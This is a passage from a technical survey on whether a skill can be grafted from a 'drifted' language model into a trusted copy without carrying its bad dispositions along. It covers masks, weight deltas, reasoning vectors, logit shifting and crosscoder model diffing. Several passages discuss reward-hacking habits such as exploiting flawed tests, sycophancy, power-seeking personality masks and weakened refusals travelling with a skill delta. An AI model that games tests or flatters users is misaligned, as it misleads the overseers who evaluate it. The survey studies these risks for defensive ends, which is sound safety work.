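The formula can be rearranged as W_original + mask ⊙ (W_fine-tuned − W_original), where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. This is task arithmetic with some entries of the delta set to zero.

Choosing the mask by selecting the weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning works poorly when the region has to be very small, so Panigrahi and colleagues use that selection only as a starting point. They let each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1 and train the mask to improve the grafted model's performance on the task, keeping the pretrained and fine-tuned weights fixed. They stop after 100 steps so that the mask changes in few places and remains small.

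They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a text model with roughly 100 million weights, fine-tuned on 13 classification tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable. Masks covering at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. With about 4,000 training examples per task, average accuracy fell from 92% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks that compare two sentences. GPT-2 needed 0.05% of its weights.

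The grafted models were also less overconfident. On the one-sentence tasks, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 7.5 percentage points after fine-tuning and 2.5 after grafting. Overconfidence is closer to a disposition than to a skill, so this is a modest example of a graft that kept the skill while removing much of an unwanted disposition. The small number of changed weights does not fully explain the improvement, because other methods that train a similarly small number gave worse calibration.

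These results came from models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, they found no small region that performed well on a single task. Penalising the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning brought the small regions back. Like TaLoS, though, the penalty has to be in place before training begins.

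In another experiment, they fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and learned a separate mask for each. This is closer to the operator's problem than adding separately trained deltas, because one delta contains all eight skills. The regions hardly overlapped, and grafting one region mostly helped its own task and a few similar ones. Combining the regions of several tasks kept around 70% of the accuracy gains on those tasks. Here the small regions appeared even with AdamW. Some side effects were harder to predict. The region for one paraphrase task helped with a second, but not vice versa. A region for matching questions to answers also helped detect duplicate questions, presumably because both tasks have questions in their inputs.

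### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Training a small model to classify is very different from how developers now train reasoning and coding. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. By their summary, the training changed between 5% and 30% of the weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed examples, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

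They then repeated the training from the starting checkpoint, freezing every weight outside the changed subnetwork. They did this with both DPO, an algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and PRIME, which scores the model's own attempts. In both cases, every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value under full training. With PRIME, the restricted model scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained one.

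Sparsity gives an operator fewer weights to search, but it does not locate the skill within the delta. The delta is zero outside the subnetwork, so grafting the subnetwork also grafts the entire delta, including any disposition in it. Identifying the subnetwork also required a full training run.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the sparsity comes mainly from training on text that the model already finds likely. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model itself had written left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the usual restraint that keeps a model close to its starting point made almost no difference (68.8% of weights unchanged without it, 69.8% with it).

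### How numerical precision affects the count

Later work attributes much of the sparsity to rounding. Many models store and use their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that rounding to this format erases a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At the learning rate used in the paper, a typical training step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

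Training software usually keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the weights in which these small steps add up. Without one, rounding discards the small steps, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training then needs a higher learning rate to compensate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit values did not change from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also describes 32-bit updates that change nearly every weight, while about 99% of the 16-bit values appear unchanged. These shares of unchanged weights are higher than those for complete training runs because they cover single steps or short intervals.

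Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also found that the original count could miss small changes. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. But BF16 values are closer together for smaller weights, so a weight of 0.001 could move to the next available value and still count as unchanged. With a test suited to the format, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore still changes fewer weights, but it can change well over half of them. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. *The Path Not Taken* and Miahi and Belilovsky's paper both cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that storing the weights in 32 bits also removes most of it.

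For a graft between two models that run in BF16, the rounded delta is still the right one, because changes lost in rounding do not affect the output. But the delta's sparsity depends on the number format and the learning rate, so it is poor evidence that the skill is compact.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the full explanation either, since the changes that survive it fall in consistent places. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight checkpoint with reinforcement learning on different data, including mathematics and code. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues had found a similar overlap between runs with different data, random seeds and algorithms.

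This consistency makes it harder to find a skill by its location. If training on mathematics and training on code change many of the same weights, a map of the changed weights reflects the starting model more than the skill. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that separate reinforcement-learning runs do not converge on shared directions of change. Two runs could alter the same weights in different directions, and the difference between their skills would then lie in the values of the changes rather than their positions. Findings on position also differ, with Mukherjee and colleagues reporting changes spread evenly over nearly all layers and *Sparsity Curse* reporting most of them in the middle layers.

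### Scaling and rotation of whole matrices

Individual weights may be the wrong unit. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, describe the change to each matrix as a whole, using the singular value decomposition. This writes a matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the singular values in Σ determine how strongly the matrix stretches each input direction on its way to the output. He and Cao find that post-training, their term for instruction tuning and for training on long worked solutions, has approximately this effect:

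W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

Here α is a single number that multiplies all the main singular values, and Q is a rotation applied to both the input and output directions.

To test the first part, they took an instruction-tuned mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights and replaced its singular values with those of the base model, multiplied by a constant. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 85.6%, compared with 85.1% before the replacement. Using singular values from a different pretrained model reduced accuracy to zero. To test the second part, they undid the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices, and accuracy again fell to zero. Reconstructing the missing rotation from the other side brought it back to 84.5%. So most of what post-training added seems to be in the rotations, and the two rotations have to match.

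Zhu and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning distorts the singular values more than reinforcement learning does, so the formula may fit some models better than others. To the extent that it holds, separating skill from disposition by location looks harder, because a rotation generally alters a great many entries of a matrix at once, and deleting some of those entries leaves something that is no longer a rotation. The formula also has the same form for instruction tuning, which largely teaches conduct, and for training on worked solutions, which largely teaches reasoning, so an operator could not use that form to tell a skill delta from a disposition delta.

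He and Cao do find that reasoning models differ in one way, with unusually large scaling factors in the matrices that produce the attention layers' output. They suggest that this encourages longer reasoning by making the model less likely to end its answer when its predictions don't clearly favor stopping or continuing. If they are right, part of the persistence that looks like skill on a benchmark would come from a change of scale. An operator could test this by resetting the scaling factors.

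### Channels that respond to an ability

Another approach is to find the parts of a model that behave differently when it uses an ability. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this with channels in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*. A channel is one output of a weight matrix, computed from one row of its weights. They give the same text to two related models, record every channel's activation in both, and average the absolute difference over the words of the answer. They treat the 1% of channels with the largest average differences (17,505 in their main experiment) as specific to the ability the text calls for.

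The main pair of models was a general Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and a version specialised in mathematics. The table shows how much the top channels for different abilities overlapped. Two random selections would share about 1% of their channels.

| | English maths | Arabic maths | English science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic maths | 25.3% | | |
| English science | 67.6% | 31.3% | |
| Arabic science | 21.0% | 80.9% | 26.5% |

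The natural disentanglement that Jin and colleagues describe applies mainly to languages. Mathematics and science in the same language share between two thirds and four fifths of their channels, so the method separates Arabic from English far better than one subject from another. The channels the method selects overlap by only 4% to 6% with those whose weights changed most. Panigrahi and colleagues had likewise found that how far a weight moves is a poor guide to its importance for a skill.

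To transfer an ability, they add the scaled difference between the two models' weights to the selected rows only. In their main test, the mathematics model had lost much of its ability in science, and they tried to restore it in nine languages without harming the model's mathematics in English and Chinese. Changing 4.7% of the weights raised its science score from 12.3% to 16.0%, while its mathematics score fell from 88.2% to 87.4%. Adding the whole difference in the ordinary way raised science to only 13.4%. A short round of fine-tuning after the transfer brought science to 19.2% and mathematics to 85.0%, compared with 16.7% and 81.2% for the same fine-tuning without a transfer.

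The general model that supplied the ability scored only 25.5% in science. The questions come from GPQA, which has four options per question, so guessing would give about 25%. The mathematics model's score of 12.3% is well below that, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Part of what the transfer restored may therefore have been a tendency to answer in the expected form rather than knowledge of science. The ranking of channels can't settle this, because it reflects any difference between the two models on science questions, including differences in style or caution.

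The advantage also depended on how far apart the models were. Three specialised versions of LLaMA-2 had changed much less from their common origin, and for them the selected channels averaged 41.8% across mathematics, science and code, compared with 41.6% for ordinary task arithmetic.

### Subnetworks for personalities

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* that masks can also isolate personality traits. They mask the weights of a single model rather than a delta. Using a small set of texts typical of a personality, they score each weight by its size multiplied by the average activation it receives, then keep the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero. A second version, for opposite traits, favours the weights whose activations differ most between the two.

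The best mask for Llama-2-13B produced the target answer to questions about seeking power 56.5% of the time, compared with 41.0% for a prompt describing the trait and 64.0% for fine-tuning. The method was less reliable for the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, where the best setting converted the model to the intended type in 75% of cases. It separated introversion from extraversion and thinking from feeling fairly well. It did poorly at separating intuition from sensing and judging from perceiving, and models often ended up as a neighbouring type.

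A possible reason is that the masks for opposite traits were so similar. Those for introversion and extraversion differed by only 1.34% on average, and those for the two weak scales by about 0.75%, so opposite personalities use almost the same subnetwork. The masked model also kept most of its general ability. One set of masks lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 37.8% to 36.2%, and its score on a test of everyday reasoning from 67.5% to 65.3%. The subnetwork is therefore not specific to personality. Ye and colleagues only delete weights from an existing model, so their results show that the model could already express these traits, not where fine-tuning would put a new one.

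None of these experiments measured the overlap between the region for a skill and the region for a trait. The existing masks can't be compared directly, because Panigrahi and colleagues select entries of a delta, while Ye and colleagues select weights of the original model. A direct test would be to learn one mask for a skill and another for a trait from the same drifted model's delta, then compare their overlap with chance. The test should also include grafting each region alone and measuring both the skill and the trait.

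Behaviour provides some indirect evidence. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) steered Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights towards different personas. Their ability to follow instructions changed markedly at every size, while reasoning changed less in the larger models. Reasoning may therefore be easier to separate from character than instruction-following, but the experiments did not examine which weights were responsible.

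### Sufficient and exclusive regions

A region of the weights is sufficient for a skill if grafting it gives the trusted copy the skill, and exclusive to the skill if grafting it changes nothing else. Panigrahi and colleagues optimise their masks for task performance and size, which makes a region sufficient and small but does not select for exclusivity. Their tests on eight tasks provide some evidence that a region is exclusive relative to the other tasks, but they did not test whether grafting it also changed the model's conduct.

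Suppose a delta has two non-zero entries. The first adds 3 to the skill score and 1 to an unwanted trait, and the second adds 0.1 to the skill and nothing to the trait. The smallest region that recovers at least 95% of the skill is the first entry alone, which keeps about 97% of the skill and all of the unwanted trait. Searching for a smaller region would not separate the skill from the trait.

A small region of a large model is also large enough to hold a disposition. In a model with 7 billion weights, 0.01% is 700,000 numbers, far more than it takes to write down a rule such as "agree with the user". If the disposition raises the score on the skill test, as cheating does when the test gives credit for exploits, the search will favour the weights that carry it.

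An operator also learns little about what to leave out from finding a sufficient region. A network may hold the same trait in several places, so excluding one sufficient region doesn't guarantee that the rest of the delta is free of the trait. The operator could instead add a second term to the mask search that penalises any change in the trusted copy's behaviour on a set of disposition prompts. That would favour exclusive regions, but only for the traits that the prompts reveal. Such a region may also not exist, as in the earlier example with three weights.

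## Can a skill delta be moved to another copy, and what travels with it?

An operator can leave a disposition behind by selecting weights, or by subtracting a second model that has the disposition but not the skill. Either method produces a set of weight changes that the operator has to add to a copy that may not be the one they came from. The trusted copy may have received other updates since the drifted model split off, or a different version of the model may have learned the skill. Researchers have moved deltas between copies mainly to avoid repeating training, so their experiments show much more about which skills survive the move than about what comes with them.

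### Reasoning vectors

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, used subtraction to isolate what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning. They took two public models that came from the same Qwen2.5 checkpoint and had trained on the same school mathematics problems, the training set of GSM8K. One had learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked solutions. The other had learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rates several attempts at each problem against one another. The reasoning vector is the difference between them:

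reasoning vector = W_GRPO − W_SFT

Both donors saw the same problems, so any knowledge that both absorbed should be in both sets of weights and disappear from the difference. To see what remains, let W be the starting weights, K the changes that both runs made, and s and r the changes that only supervised fine-tuning or only reinforcement learning made:

- W_SFT = W + K + s
- W_GRPO = W + K + r
- W_GRPO − W_SFT = r − s

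The vector contains everything that only reinforcement learning changed, minus everything that only imitation changed. If imitation made its model terse, adding the vector would push the recipient away from terseness. If reinforcement learning taught its model to exploit the scoring rule, that habit stays in the vector in full. The subtraction cancels whatever the donors have in common, and Zbeeb and colleagues matched their donors for knowledge, not for disposition. To cancel a disposition, an operator would need a second donor that had picked up the same disposition without the skill. An operator who has only a trusted copy and a drifted model doesn't have such a donor.

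The paper also describes the GRPO model as "further trained" on the same data, which may mean that reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model. The vector would then be what reinforcement learning changed, including any new habits.

They added the vector at full strength to Qwen2.5-Instruct, the developer's own instruction-tuned model. The table shows accuracy for the version with 1.5 billion weights.

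| Benchmark | Unmodified | With vector | With vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 54.9% | 57.1% | 59.2% |
| BigBenchHard (logic and multi-step puzzles) | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% |

The paper's headline gains of 4.9, 4.3 and 12.3 percentage points compare the last column with the first, but the last column also includes an instruction to think step by step, which the unmodified model did not receive. The vector alone added 2.6, 2.2 and 10.2 points. The 2.2-point gain on HumanEval is only about four of its 164 problems, and every figure comes from a single run. In the 7-billion-weight model, the vector alone added 3.6 points on GSM8K, 2.5 on HumanEval and only 0.9 on BigBenchHard, and it lowered the score on a set of science questions by 1.5 points.

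The largest gain is the hardest to interpret. Guessing would score about 14% on two of the five BigBenchHard tasks that Zbeeb and colleagues used and 25% on a third, so the unmodified model's average of 6.7% suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form. They observe that the model's answers became more consistently formatted after they added the vector. Their GSM8K baselines also look low. They report 55.3% for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-weight model, whereas Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, measured 87.7% for the same model before instruction tuning. If the scoring missed many correct answers, a vector that only improved the formatting would seem to have improved the reasoning.

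Subtracting the vector lowered GSM8K accuracy to 33.4%, which the paper reports as a loss of 11.8 points. Zbeeb and colleagues call the effects of adding and subtracting the vector symmetric, but the loss is more than four times the 2.6 points gained from adding it. Models are also easier to damage than to improve. Subtracting a random vector of the same size, as Ilharco and colleagues did for images, would show how much of the loss is due to the vector's direction.

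Tests on altered problems give better evidence that something general moved. When the researchers made GSM8K problems harder, added irrelevant numbers and typing errors, or shuffled the sentences, the vector alone still raised the score by 2.6 to 3.7 points. A vector from reinforcement learning on code raised the mathematics score by 2.1 points. A better grasp of logic or a stronger habit of working in steps could explain this.

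### Transfer between versions of a model

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, moved entire fine-tuning deltas from one release of a model to another. Meta published Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1 both as pretrained models and as instruction-tuned ones. The researchers subtracted the pretrained weights from the instruction-tuned weights of one version, then added the result to the pretrained weights of the other:

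new model = W_target + (W_source, fine-tuned − W_source)

Each pretrained model can be tested with no delta, with its own delta and with the other model's, so this is in effect a swap experiment. The table gives the scores of the 8-billion-weight models on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

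| Pretrained weights | Delta | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | none | 17.3% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.0 | from 3.0 | 28.8% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.0 | from 3.1 | 44.7% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | none | 19.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | from 3.0 | 29.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | from 3.1 | 50.3% | 80.5% |

The mathematics score depends mostly on the delta. The delta from Llama 3.0 gives about 29% in either model, while the delta from Llama 3.1 gives 45% to 50%. Much of Llama 3.1 Instruct's advantage in competition mathematics is therefore in its fine-tuning delta, and most of that advantage carries over to Llama 3.0. The 3.1 delta transferred less well on GPQA's science questions, where it raised Llama 3.0 only from 22.3% to 25.9%, whereas Llama 3.0's own delta raised it to 31.5%.

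Another of their experiments is closer to a graft, because the recipient was already instruction-tuned. They trained Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages and added the resulting deltas to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the recipient's score rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish, matching the fine-tuned donor, and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. It fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala, where the recipient had already outscored the fine-tuned donor.

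They also moved deltas from Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 in three stages of fine-tuning. Llama 3.0 scored 55.6% on GSM8K on its own and 71.8% with the delta from the supervised stage. Its score rose to 81.1% with the delta that also included DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 85.1% with the delta that also included a final round of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 itself scored 87.9%. The DPO stage added 9 points in mathematics and 14 on IFEval. Developers use this stage largely to shape conduct, but an operator who left it out to avoid its effects on conduct would also lose some of the gain in mathematics.

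### When the transfer fails

Lin and colleagues looked for the limits of the method using OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They chose five checkpoints, three from the long first stage and two from a shorter second stage with more scientific and mathematical text. They fine-tuned all five on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and then exchanged the deltas.

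The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 75.5% after it. With a delta from the middle of the second stage, it scored 77.1%, slightly better than with its own. The delta from the end of the first stage gave 70.3%. The two deltas from earlier in that stage gave only 17.3% and 19.6%, so they destroyed most of the skill the model already had. The delta from the last checkpoint did not help the first one, whose score fell from 13.2% to 11.9%.

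All five checkpoints come from one training run, and each is a direct ancestor of those after it, so a shared ancestor is not enough. The recipient also has to be close to the model that learned the delta. Lin and colleagues attribute the successes to linear mode connectivity, which two models have if every model on the straight line between their weights performs about as well as the worse of the two.

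An operator who adds a partial delta to the exact checkpoint where the drifted model started avoids this difficulty, which arises once the trusted copy has had substantial training of its own. Further fine-tuning can repair a failed transfer, and it raised the score of one model from 19.6% to 78.6%. But this extra training can change the disposition again, a risk the graft was meant to avoid.

Deltas can also fail because the recipient lacks the skills they build on. Lin and colleagues added OLMo's finished instruction-tuning delta to a very early checkpoint that scored 25.0% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options. The score fell to 1.4%, so the model had apparently lost even the ability to answer in the right form.

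### Re-basin methods

Differences in unit order, which Song and Zheng describe, interfere with transfer between unrelated models. Suppose that in model A the first unit of a layer responds to curves and the second to straight edges, while in model B the order is reversed. If A's delta strengthens the first unit, adding it to B strengthens the response to straight edges instead of curves. Swapping the delta's two entries before adding it would fix this.

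Re-basin methods look for such swaps across a whole network. If a permutation matrix P reorders the outputs of one layer, and the next layer's weights undo the reordering, the network computes exactly what it did before:

W₁ → P·W₁ and W₂ → W₂·Pᵀ

Every network therefore has many equivalent versions. Git Re-Basin, an earlier method, searches for the version of model A whose weights best match those of model B, measured by their dot product. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani et al., 2025) adapts this idea to transformers. A transformer's attention layers contain several heads that work in parallel, and mixing units from different heads would change what the layer computes. The paper's method, TransFusion, therefore first pairs whole heads by comparing their singular values, which do not depend on the order of the units, and then matches the units within each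 pair. It applies the same reordering to A's delta and adds the result to B, without using any data or training.

They tested it on two CLIP image models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Adding a delta for house numbers directly to the second model lowered its accuracy on house numbers from 46.0% to 24.0%. Adding the reordered delta instead raised it to 49.6%. On satellite photographs, accuracy fell by 7.6 points with the direct method and rose by 5.0 with the reordered delta. Reordering also reduced side effects on a separate set of images, where accuracy fell by about 16 points when they added either delta directly and by less than half a point after reordering.

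These gains are small, given that fine-tuning had taken the donor model well above 95% on both tasks, so most of the skill did not transfer. Choosing a separate scaling factor for each layer, using ten labelled examples per category, raised the gains to about 10 points. A similar experiment with CLIP's text encoders produced gains of between 2.5 and 6.5 points on four language tasks.

A permutation can help only where each unit in one model has a counterpart in the other. If model B represents curves through a combination of several units, no reordering will align the two models, which may be why so little of the skill transferred. For now, re-basin makes a harmful transfer roughly harmless but not very useful. Rinaldi and colleagues did not test generative language models, where a mismatch could do more damage.

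### The angle between deltas

Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, offer a candidate measure for predicting whether a transfer will work. It comes from their work on distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger one. They removed about half the layers of a pretrained model, trained the resulting student to recover, and recorded the weight change. They then added this change to students cut from instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same model, to avoid training each one separately.

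They also trained those students directly and compared each student's own delta with the borrowed one. They measured alignment by the cosine between the two deltas, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Transfer was reliable for instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and OLMo and for Qwen models that can switch reasoning on and off, which had cosines between 0.73 and 0.75. It was partly reliable for dedicated reasoning models, at 0.57 and 0.64, and least reliable for Llama, at 0.30. The deltas had nearly equal lengths throughout, so they differed mainly in direction.

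If two deltas have equal length and cosine c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c) times that length. For c = 0.74, the borrowed delta differs from the right one by 0.72 of its length. For c = 0.30, the difference is 1.18 times its length, so adding the borrowed delta leaves the recipient further from its target weights than adding nothing. Yet even in Llama, the borrowed delta did better on mathematics than the other low-compute method tested, so distance between weights does not determine behaviour.

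Computing the cosine requires the recipient's own delta, and getting that delta means doing the training that the transfer was meant to avoid. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining a successful transfer than for predicting one. The evidence is also only a correlation across seven models, as Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge, and their deltas mostly repair missing layers instead of teaching a new skill.

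One of their failures shows that a delta can damage how a model behaves while leaving its knowledge in place. Reasoning models put special markers around their private working to separate it from the final answer. The pretrained student had never learned to use these markers, and some reasoning models wrote them incorrectly after the student's delta was added to them. Their IFEval scores dropped because the test covers only the text after the closing marker, but their general knowledge scores stayed high.

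### Transfer through output probabilities

Ouyang and colleagues avoid the problem of matching weights by not touching them. A function called softmax turns a language model's scores for the possible next tokens (words or word fragments) into probabilities. Their method, RAST, runs three models on the same text: a large pretrained model, a small model after reinforcement learning, and the same small model before it. It then adjusts the large model's scores by the difference between the small ones:

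new scores = large + λ · (small after training − small before training)

For example, suppose the large model has only two options for the next token, "so" with a score of 3 and "wait" with a score of 1. It would write "wait" 12% of the time. If reinforcement learning raised the small model's score for "wait" by 3 and left "so" unchanged, then at λ = 1 the large model's score for "so" stays at 3 and its score for "wait" rises to 4. It would then write "wait" 73% of the time, and be more likely to stop and check its work.

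The models share only their vocabulary, so they can have different sizes and store features in different places. The method requires running three models for every token. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model scored 68.6%. The shift from a 14-billion-weight model raised this to 80.7%, close to the 81.3% from training the large model directly with reinforcement learning. Shifts from smaller models helped less, and the one from the 7-billion-weight model gave 79.0%. On AIME, a harder competition, the best shift raised the score from 3.3% to 18.3%, but direct training reached 27.6%.

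Ouyang and colleagues chose this design because they suspect that reinforcement learning mainly brings out reasoning that the pretrained model could already do. They gave the pretrained 32-billion-weight model solutions written by its trained version and had it predict each next token. Its top choice matched the solution more than 95% of the time, and the mismatches were mostly where the trained model checked a step, went back or tried another approach. If they are right, much of the reasoning skill being transferred is a disposition to check and persist. However, 5% of a 1,000-token solution is 50 tokens, and those could include ideas that the pretrained model would not have had. The larger shortfall on AIME also suggests that direct training adds something that the small model's shift lacks.

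RAST could appeal to an operator because it leaves the trusted copy's weights unchanged, and the shift can be reduced or switched off at any time. But the shift includes every change in the small model's preferences, not only those that help with mathematics. Ouyang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers used similar arithmetic on scores to control a model's style and toxicity. If the small model had learned to exploit flaws in its tests, the shift would favour the tokens that begin an exploit, just as it favours "wait".

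### Manners, refusals and confidence

Besides teaching a model skills, instruction tuning sets its tone, how confident it sounds and which requests it refuses. When Lin and colleagues moved a complete instruction-tuning delta, they presumably moved all of this too, but their benchmarks cover only knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following.

One of their results suggests that conduct can transfer more fully than skill. They added OLMo's finished instruction-tuning delta to the checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage. The checkpoint's IFEval score rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, close to the finished model's 75.6%, but its GSM8K score rose only from 24.4% to 40.2%, far short of the finished model's 85.3%. The checkpoint had not been trained on the second stage's mathematical text, so the delta could more easily make it follow instructions than make it good at mathematics.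 IFEval measures the ability to follow instructions as well as the inclination, but a similar imbalance would be unwelcome in a graft meant to transfer skill.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), Hu, Minixhofer and Collier measured skill, safety and confidence in the same family of merged models. They mixed the weights of a pretrained model with those of its instruction-tuned version, which in effect adds only part of the fine-tuning delta. The table shows their results for Google's Gemma-3-12B. A higher ToxiGen score means safer behaviour towards toxic content, and a higher WMDP score means more knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test.

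| Share of delta | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems | ToxiGen | WMDP | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2% | 56.2% | 2 points |
| 50% | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3% | 58.8% | 27 points |
| 90% | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 58.3% | 43 points |
| 100% | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4% | 56.4% | 53 points |

Scaling the delta down by a tenth barely changed mathematics and instruction-following scores, but removed about two thirds of the improvement on ToxiGen. A scaled-down delta can keep a skill and lose a disposition, but here it lost one that developers want to keep. Overconfidence grew fairly steadily with the share of the delta applied, so an operator could not set λ by watching just one of the two dispositions. The pattern is not general, because in Qwen2.5-7B the same reduction lowered both ToxiGen (from 82.8% to 58.1%) and the instruction-following score, IFEval (from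 71.4% to 56.8%).

Gemma's ToxiGen score is exactly 43.2% for the pretrained model and the three mixtures closest to it, which could mean that these models gave the same answer to every item. If so, the jump between 90% and 100% might reflect a threshold in how the model responds to the test, and its behavior elsewhere may have changed more gradually.

Other results in the same experiment show little harm. WMDP scores stayed within 3 points for Gemma and about 4 for Qwen, so mixing did not make much more dangerous knowledge available. Qwen mixtures scored as low as 57.8% on ToxiGen, against 60.3% for the pretrained model, which does not quite support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that no mixture is less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. An operator with a trusted copy also needs to know whether the graft is less safe than that copy, which a comparison with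 the pretrained model does not show.

Hu and colleagues' study had no badly behaved donor, so the safety loss came from weakening a good disposition, which is a separate danger from importing a bad one. A skill delta from a well-behaved model could also weaken a trusted copy's refusals if it disturbed the weights they depend on. Neither a mathematics test nor an inspection of the donor would reveal the damage.

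None of these experiments moves a skill from a donor with a known bad disposition to a trusted copy and then measures both the skill and the disposition in the result. Until one does, it is safer to assume that the disposition moves with the skill. Zbeeb and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Rinaldi and colleagues all move complete deltas, and their methods do nothing to favour the part that carries the skill.

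## How does a crosscoder compare a base model with its fine-tuned version?

Benchmark scores show whether a skill survived a transfer, but little about what else was transferred with it. Researchers can investigate this with model diffing, by comparing the activations of the trusted copy and the drifted model on the same text. One of the main tools is the crosscoder, which describes both models with a single list of concepts and estimates which concepts only one model uses.

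### The origins of model diffing

After a program is updated, programmers usually read a "diff", which lists the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea of reviewing AI models in the same way to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. An early public description is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a post about the team's leader. The post describes comparing models in terms of high-level concepts and suggests that an overseer could use such comparisons to follow how a model changes during training.

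Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so the diff should be much smaller and easier to understand than the whole model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, also expect the diff to contain most of what matters for safety and leave out many abilities that don't. This is plausible when fine-tuning mainly turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, but if a drifted model has also learned a new skill, the diff will include that skill too.

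### Sparse dictionaries

Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running vector of activations called the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. An entry rarely corresponds to a single concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent many more concepts than the vector has entries, because each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are active at once.

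A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by multiplying each number by a learned direction and adding the results. Each entry in the list is called a latent, or a "feature" in Anthropic's papers. Researchers infer what a latent stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active, and they can get it wrong.

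Training a separate autoencoder on each model would make the two hard to compare, because latent 500 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to latent 500 in the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives this as a reason to use a crosscoder to track concepts across pretraining checkpoints.

### One dictionary for two models

To train a crosscoder, researchers run both models on the same text and record their activations at the same layer. Each token then has a pair of vectors, h_base and h_tuned. The encoder reads both and computes one activity for each latent j:

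f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,tuned · h_tuned + b_j)

The vectors e_j,base and e_j,tuned and the constant b_j are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder uses this one activity to rebuild both vectors, but has a separate direction for each model:

- h_base ≈ Σ_j f_j · d_j,base + c_base
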